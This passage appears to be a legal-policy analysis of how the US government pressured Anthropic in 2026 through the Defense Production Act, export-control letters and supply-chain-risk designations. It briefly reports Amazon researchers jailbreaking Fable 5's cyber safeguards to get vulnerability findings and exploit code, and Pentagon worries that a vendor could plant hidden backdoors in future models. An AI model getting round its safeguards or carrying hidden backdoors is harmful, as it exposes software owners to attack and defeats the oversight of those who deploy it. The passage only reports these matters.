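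Bullock thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein leaned slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broad. The statute's text supports that view, but the government's case is weaker under Commerce's own allocation policy. By Rozenshtein's account, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. The Pentagon would therefore have had trouble showing a shortage of models available on its terms. It could have argued that no substitute was ready for the work Claude was already doing, but that shortage would be temporary, and would justify a temporary order better than a permanent change to the contract.

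Hegseth's other threat, the designation, would also have complicated the case. To justify a DPA order, the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic's technology essential to the national defence, while to justify the designation it had to treat the company as a danger to government systems. Rozenshtein found the two positions difficult to reconcile, and Anthropic's lawyers would certainly have pointed out the conflict.

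#### A retrained model

A contract can forbid a use that the model would perform. Firms also train models to refuse some requests, and changing the contract does not remove that training. Hegseth could therefore have gone further and demanded a version of Claude retrained without its safety restrictions.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government order one. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly, so that a company may have to accept orders for things it does not ordinarily make. He objects that if Congress had wanted this, it should have said so clearly in the law. The regulations let a firm refuse an order for a service it does not perform, again unless Commerce directs otherwise. The major questions doctrine would also count against the government.

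The DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and officials could argue that retraining a model fits that definition. They could also cite March 2020, when Trump directed his health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it did not normally produce. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist company and did not fight the order in court, so the episode shows little about whether the government could force an unwilling firm to comply.

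Apple is the nearest example of a technology firm that did refuse. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI wanted the company's help to get into locked iPhones, including by writing software to defeat the phones' security. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn denied one request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. In California another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write the software. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone by other means. No appeals court decided whether the government could compel this kind of help.

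The comparison with the Apple cases only partly favours an AI firm. In those cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills gaps in courts' powers but does not expressly authorize the government to make a company produce anything. The DPA does, so the government would start from a stronger position. But the Brooklyn judge's objection would still apply if a court found that Congress had authorized orders only for existing products.

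Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a firm's decisions about how to train a model count as editorial choices, an order to reverse them might force the firm to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Anthropic could have raised this argument, but its success would have been uncertain.

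The Pentagon can measure whether it has received the computing power it ordered, but it would also need to judge whether an unwilling firm had retrained a model as well as it could, which is much harder. A court could order the firm to try, but the Pentagon might still receive a worse model than the one it already had.

#### The value of the threat

Hegseth may have been able to get what he wanted without a lawful order. Baker notes that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through consultation, and Rozenshtein suggested in February that the legal uncertainty might be intentional. A firm has good reason to settle when it faces criminal penalties, an untested statute and a Friday deadline.

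Anthropic refused anyway, and Hegseth did not carry out this part of his threat. The record does not show why he chose the designation instead. One plausible reason is that a DPA order would have tied the Pentagon to an unwilling supplier and risked a court ruling on the limits of Title I. Not using the DPA left those limits uncertain, which may help the Pentagon in future negotiations.

### A power that keeps expiring

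Title I is a temporary law that Congress has renewed many times. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, extended it again to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released another stopgap funding bill (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund the government until 19 March 2027. A new funding date would not by itself extend Title I, because section 717 of the DPA sets the Act's expiry date and Congress has to amend that date separately, as it did in September.

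A lapse would stop new orders under Title I but would not cancel every contract already made under it. Section 707, which protects firms from their customers' claims, does not expire. Commerce's priority rules also draw on a section of the Selective Service Act that covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so rated orders for aircraft parts could continue during a lapse. That section is a poor fit for access to a model that runs on the firm's own servers, because such access is a service.

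Congress is also considering a longer renewal with tighter conditions. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. It was introduced on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat (U.S. House of Representatives, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none on 15 April. In mid-August, the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate.

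H.R. 7688 would let the President use Title I only to address a national emergency that the President had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. At present the President needs only to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for the national defence. If the bill had been law in February, Hegseth could not have relied on a contract dispute alone.

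The new condition would be a weaker limit than it sounds, because the President decides when to declare a national emergency. A president determined to use Title I against an AI firm could declare one about AI, or argue that the order addressed an existing emergency. The firm could at least compare the order with a public declaration. Colin Grabow would probably find that insufficient. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention under an ever-expanding definition of national defence.

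Congress could also change the Act through the annual defence bill. A June amendment drafted for that bill, posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would restructure the DPA and keep a title on priorities and allocations. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

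The Congressional Research Service describes changes in H.R. 7688 to when the President may use the Title I power and who coordinates it. These changes would not settle whether the government can order a product that a firm does not make, or remove the use limits from one that it does. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should answer the underlying question itself by setting rules for military AI, including autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thinks that with such rules, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company with the DPA.

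## Stopping a release with export controls

The DPA mainly lets the government make firms supply things. When the Trump administration wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls instead. Export law restricts only what reaches foreign countries and foreign people, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so the order meant that Americans lost access to both models too.

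### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use items, meaning commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act is permanent, and the President does not have to declare an emergency before using it.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number that determines which countries it can go to without a licence. The most powerful AI chips are on the list. An unlisted item may still need a licence because of its end use, for example if the exporter knows that it will help a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Most other commercial products do not need a licence.

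BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a named item or transaction by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect when the company receives it, without a public comment period, and BIS does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

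Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review licence applications. The regulations give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, which is a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

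Under the deemed-export rule, a firm can also break the law by sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas, but not US citizens, permanent residents or people granted asylum.

A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, and the maximum for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If Commerce treated service to a thousand foreign customers as a thousand violations, the maximum would be at least $300 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting anything. A firm that is unsure which of its users are foreign has good reason to cut off all of them.

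In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting order, and left out models whose weights were already public. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". A year later Mayer Brown still described the rule's status as a policy of non-enforcement. When Commerce decided to act against Anthropic, it therefore had no working control on model weights and used a letter instead.

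### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the administration. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused because he did not think the risk was serious.

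The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, followed on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

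#### The government's reasons

Officials gave their reasons outside the letter, and these varied. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That official said the jailbroken model was Mythos, while Sacks and Anthropic said it was Fable.

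Concern about Chinese access may have been another reason for the controls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Two weeks later, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) added that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

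In his July testimony, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When committee members asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce.

#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic disputed the facts behind the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.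 Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this one, no company could release anything.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit that had caused the alarm. This result supports part of the company's case. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts them. The tests do not address the suspicion about China, which concerned who had access to Mythos and had little to do with Fable's safeguards.

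#### How the controls ended

The controls also cut off users who posed no evident threat. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. According to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, the longer-term risk for the United States is that foreign buyers will switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries will develop their own alternatives.

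After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly relented. His letter of 26 June let more than 100 American companies and government agencies listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", as Axios reported.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable's users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The model had been on sale for three days before the letter arrived.

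Lutnick's June letters contained conditions. According to DW, Anthropic committed in return for the withdrawal to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic says it also promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered a large allocation of computing power for government testing, and advance copies of its reports on how attackers misuse its models. For Fable, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but Fable turns away more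 harmless coding requests than before as a result.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is hard to see why Commerce needed to pull Fable off the market on a Friday evening. Kessler had named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks, and the government has not explained the apparent conflict between CAISI's assessment and Commerce's decision.

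### Whether export law allowed the order

Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He did not think it had one for the supply-chain-risk designation. The letter cited two provisions, and both fit the case poorly.

#### The provisions Lutnick cited

Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and the British government's testers. Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement under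 this rule.

The government's best reply is that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Singapore, which a control limited to China would miss. That might justify a broad licence requirement for remote customers, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the company knows and can vet, needed licences too. The military-intelligence rule also has little to do with the official's explanation to Axios, which was about protecting American government systems from attack.

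Lutnick also cited section 4817 of Title 50, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly mentions interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence. But the section applies to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In a letter published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through that process. Kessler partly answered the question a month later, when he testified that the is-informed letter had not gone through an interagency review and that he did not think it needed one. That position is reasonable for is-informed letters in general, but much weaker for one that relies on section 4817.

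#### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if Commerce could control the models, it also had to show that a foreign customer's use of one counts as an export when the weights stay on the firm's servers.

The regulations treat technology as released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS also took the view, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

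The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR, and it had little reason to do so if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

Commerce could answer that a frontier model is different because selling access to it gradually gives the model away. Someone who sends a model a huge number of questions can train another model on the answers and so copy some of its abilities, which is called distillation. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss because it has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation.

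The Harvard essay rejects the argument by comparing a model's answers to object code, the almost unreadable form into which a computer translates programmers' source code. With a lot of effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule in the EAR still exempts object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone could use them to distill the model. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers, who ask a few questions a day. It would be less persuasive for a customer whom Anthropic had caught distilling, but a letter aimed at such customers would not have affected anyone else's access.

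Rozenshtein has another theory, which avoids the problem of release. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a tool to break into computers, might meet that definition, and a user certainly receives the answers. This is the government's most promising argument, but Lutnick did not make it. In his letter, he imposed controls on the models themselves and did not identify any item that their answers would help someone build. To ban all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many such answers through, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

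#### The exception for published software

The EAR do not apply to software that a company has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The argument looks weak because Anthropic never published the weights of either model, and only approved partners could use Mythos.

But the exception creates a problem for Commerce's theory. If using Fable over the internet counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had already released it to a very large number of people before the letter arrived. Commerce could reply that customers had no right to pass the model on. The exception is much more useful to companies that publish their weights for anyone to download, and Commerce would struggle to use this kind of letter against such a model after its weights are published.

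#### What a narrower letter could do

A letter that controlled only the weights would have a much stronger legal basis, since sending the weights abroad or showing them to a foreign engineer fits the ordinary meaning of an export. It would not have taken Fable away from the public. But it could still badly hurt a frontier firm by stopping many of its researchers from working on its most important product. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might include the people best able to fix the security problem.

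Commerce could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that worry it and put models that have them into a temporary category on the control list, so every developer would know the threshold. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not propose one. He described Trump's voluntary framework as the current system and added that if companies did not follow it, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

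### Why courts can do little

Anthropic won much of its case in San Francisco under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts cancel agency orders that are arbitrary or unlawful. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including its judicial review chapter. So a firm that receives an is-informed letter cannot demand a public comment period or use the APA to challenge the letter as poorly justified.

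A firm can still argue that the official acted completely outside the statute, but this argument is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition, and compared it to "a Hail Mary pass". Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour, arguing that the Act did not allow blacklisting for human-rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction because any violation of the statute was not clear enough.

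Most of the objections to the June letter are weaker under that test. A judge might think that answering a prompt is probably not an export, but still find the statute too unclear to rule for Anthropic. A better argument is that the government did not identify the models through the section 4817 process, since that section sets out definite steps. But the government could still rely on the military-intelligence rule, which does not require those steps.

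The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. A firm could argue that the government was punishing it for its views. Anthropic would have had some evidence for this. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the earlier dispute. A firm could also argue that a model's answers are speech that its customers have a right to receive, or that due process entitled the firm to see the evidence against it. Courts take such claims seriously, but judges are reluctant to second-guess the government about national security when they must decide quickly.

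The regulations also allow an appeal within Commerce, to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. An appeal does not suspend the order, and the Under Secretary would have been reviewing a decision that the Secretary had signed.

Anthropic did not challenge any of this in court, but Legion LegalTech, the customer with staff in Canada, did. Legion, a small San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and relied on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to TechRadar, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable was informational material, which Congress has exempted from sanctions under IEEPA.

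Commerce withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued, while *Legion LegalTech v. United States* was still pending. That removed the order Legion wanted cancelled, and courts normally dismiss such a case as moot. Legion could reply that the government should not escape a ruling by withdrawing an order that it has openly reserved the right to bring back. Courts recognize that exception, but a plaintiff that has regained access has less reason to pay to argue for it.

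Anthropic had its own reasons to negotiate. It had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. Investors would also worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. A lawsuit might have taken longer than the 18 days of talks, and losing it would have confirmed that the government had this power.

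Companies can make the next letter less damaging. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A firm that could reliably establish nationality could have kept its American customers in June. But it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, and these checks would make it easier for the government to issue an order against foreigners, because fewer Americans would complain.

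### Chip licences as leverage

Export controls on chips give the government a second hold over AI companies that want to build data centres abroad. Under the EAR, exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, where cheap energy and state money have attracted American AI companies. The EAR do not stop an American developer from buying chips for a data centre in the United States.

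OpenAI, for instance, announced in 2025 that it would build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, a local technology company. That November, Commerce authorized G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The government can therefore slow or reshape such a project without giving OpenAI an order. A refusal to authorize the chips would also be difficult to challenge, for the same reasons as an is-informed letter.

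Chipmakers are more exposed, because they have a lot of foreign revenue to lose. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls on China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could have licences if they gave the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales, an arrangement that no export regulation provided for.

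This arrangement had two legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. To win a suit outside the Administrative Procedure Act, a firm needs a specific prohibition like the fee ban. But a company that has agreed to pay for access to the Chinese market has no wish to sue, and outsiders would have trouble showing the payment harmed them. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had not published a regulation requiring it.

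The administration then found a safer way to collect. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the new arrangement required them to pass through the United States for testing before going to China. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on them as they entered the country, using a law on imports that threaten national security. The government could now describe the payment as an import duty, although its purpose was to take a share of an export sale.

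The same week, Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. Under the January rule, an applicant has to certify that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips, and it cannot send China more than half as much of a product as it sells in the United States. The second condition means Nvidia has to keep supplying American AI developers if it wants to sell more H200s in China.

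## Shutting a firm out of government work: supply-chain-risk designations

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic began in March and was still in force in November, whereas the June export controls on the company lasted 18 days. The exclusion affects only military work, and the government has so far won in the one court that can review it. The government lost in another court when it tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every military contractor.

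### Three ways to cut off a supplier

The government needs almost no justification to decline to buy. Since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), courts have treated its choice of suppliers much like a private customer's, though officials may not drop a contractor to punish its speech. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying from Anthropic, the company could still have bid for later contracts or worked as a subcontractor.

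An exclusion order goes further. The Pentagon stops buying from the supplier and also makes its contractors keep the supplier's products out of what they provide to the military. For example, a company that builds intelligence software for the Army could not put Claude in it but could still use Claude to run its own payroll.

Hegseth declared in his post of 27 February that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would cover even activity unrelated to military contracts, such as payroll. No statute lets a defence secretary order this. The government's lawyers conceded the point, but at the March hearing they would not agree to an injunction against the boycott, and Hegseth never withdrew the order. Contractors had reason to obey it even though it was plainly unlawful because, as Lin noted, the Pentagon could enforce it quietly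 by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

The government also has an ordinary procedure, called debarment, for banning bad contractors. Agencies use it mainly for fraud or serious failures to perform, and the company can contest the facts. Other contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. Instead of trying to debar Anthropic, Hegseth used two statutes that Congress wrote to protect government technology from sabotage.

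### What the two statutes require

Section 3252 of Title 10 began as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2011. Congress worried that, as the technology industry spread around the world, suppliers could slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which extended a similar power to civilian agencies.

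| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense or of a military service | The head of any executive agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product or service |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
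| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No special route | The agency head can act first and give notice later |
| Effect on contractors | They must keep the supplier out of covered systems | They must keep the supplier out of covered work for that agency |
| Where to sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Both statutes require the written determinations on necessity and less intrusive measures. Under section 3252, the Secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. These internal checks matter more because the supplier may not be told anything until the decision is final. The Secretary can also limit disclosure of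 his reasons, which restricts review in court, but the government did not do so in Anthropic's case.

Section 3252 covers only the Pentagon, and a determination under section 4713 covers only the agency that makes it, so neither section lets one official ban a supplier from the whole government. The 2018 Act has a separate procedure for wider exclusion orders, which involves a council of several agencies, but Trump did not rely on it in his post of 27 February.

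Officials more often use the supply-chain-risk label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Anthropic is American, and the Pentagon did not accuse it of working for another country.

### From contract talks to two lawsuits

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It argued that AI makes things possible in mass surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

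The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Lin, gives the fullest account of what happened next. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not raise any security concerns about the model, but he ended the meeting with his ultimatum. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

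Trump posted his government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the designation and the boycott a little over an hour later. Counting from that day, the case went as follows:

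- Day 3 (2 March): Michael, who is negotiating the contract, writes the memorandum that justifies the designation.
- Day 4 (3 March): Hegseth makes formal determinations under both statutes.
- Day 10 (9 March): Anthropic sues in San Francisco and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- Day 27 (26 March): Lin grants a preliminary injunction but delays its effect for a week.
- Day 34 (2 April): The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit.
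- Day 40 (8 April): The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but speeds up the case.
- Day 81 (19 May): The D.C. Circuit hears argument.
- Day 181 (27 August): Lin gives final judgment.
- Day 210 (25 September): The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion.

### The Pentagon's case for exclusion

In his memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He warned that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

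Michael also noted that, while American forces were fighting, an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael could not point to any attempt by the company to stop it.

The claim about shutting Claude down failed because the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. Michael made the claim in a court declaration on 17 March and left it out of his next one a week later. The government then focused on future models, arguing that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a new version of Claude and that the Pentagon might not notice before relying on it.

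This concern is more serious because people cannot read a model's weights to learn how it will behave, and testers cannot try every situation. A commander who has lost confidence in a supplier has good reason to want its product removed before it fails. But the concern applies to every AI company, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

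### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had mainly punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Michael's own memorandum was important evidence, because in it he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon had also accepted restrictions on Claude for about two years, and its files contained no record of a supply-chain concern before 2 March.

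The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February gives this some support, since it depended on whether Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses", not on whether it stopped giving interviews. Lin answered that the government had undermined its own argument, because if the danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model, signing the contract would not have removed it. She also thought Michael's continued negotiations showed that officials were willing to make a deal once they had made a public example of the company.

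Courts normally give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that this freedom did not apply, because an ordinary customer does not order thousands of other companies to join a boycott. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that is more lenient toward the government. At the July hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

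The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read the statute as covering hidden sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. She reasoned that if insisting on contract terms made a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer restrict the Secretary.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and he did not discuss them in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Michael, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, wrote the risk assessment. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulations. Michael was also a poor choice to assess the risk because he was bargaining with the company.

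Lin held separately that Anthropic had a constitutional right to hear the accusations and answer them before the government acted. A reply would have been useful because the company could have explained at once that it had no way to switch Claude off. The Pentagon had no evidence of an emergency that prevented it from waiting.

### Why the Washington court let the exclusion stand

#### The refusal of a stay

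Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dealt only with section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April. They found that the balance of harms favoured the government. They weighed what they considered a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI, and from which suppliers, during a war.

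The interim results conflict less than they appear to. Lin considered the boycott, the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation. By 8 April her injunction had suspended all three, so the D.C. Circuit had only the loss of Pentagon work to weigh. Anthropic's win in San Francisco may therefore have made it harder to get a stay from the D.C. Circuit.

The judges also disagreed about the kind of harm involved. The D.C. Circuit emphasised financial harm, which rarely justifies emergency relief, while Lin treated the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable. She also did not think her injunction put a judge in charge of military purchasing, because it let the Pentagon switch suppliers at any time.

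#### The argument and the ruling

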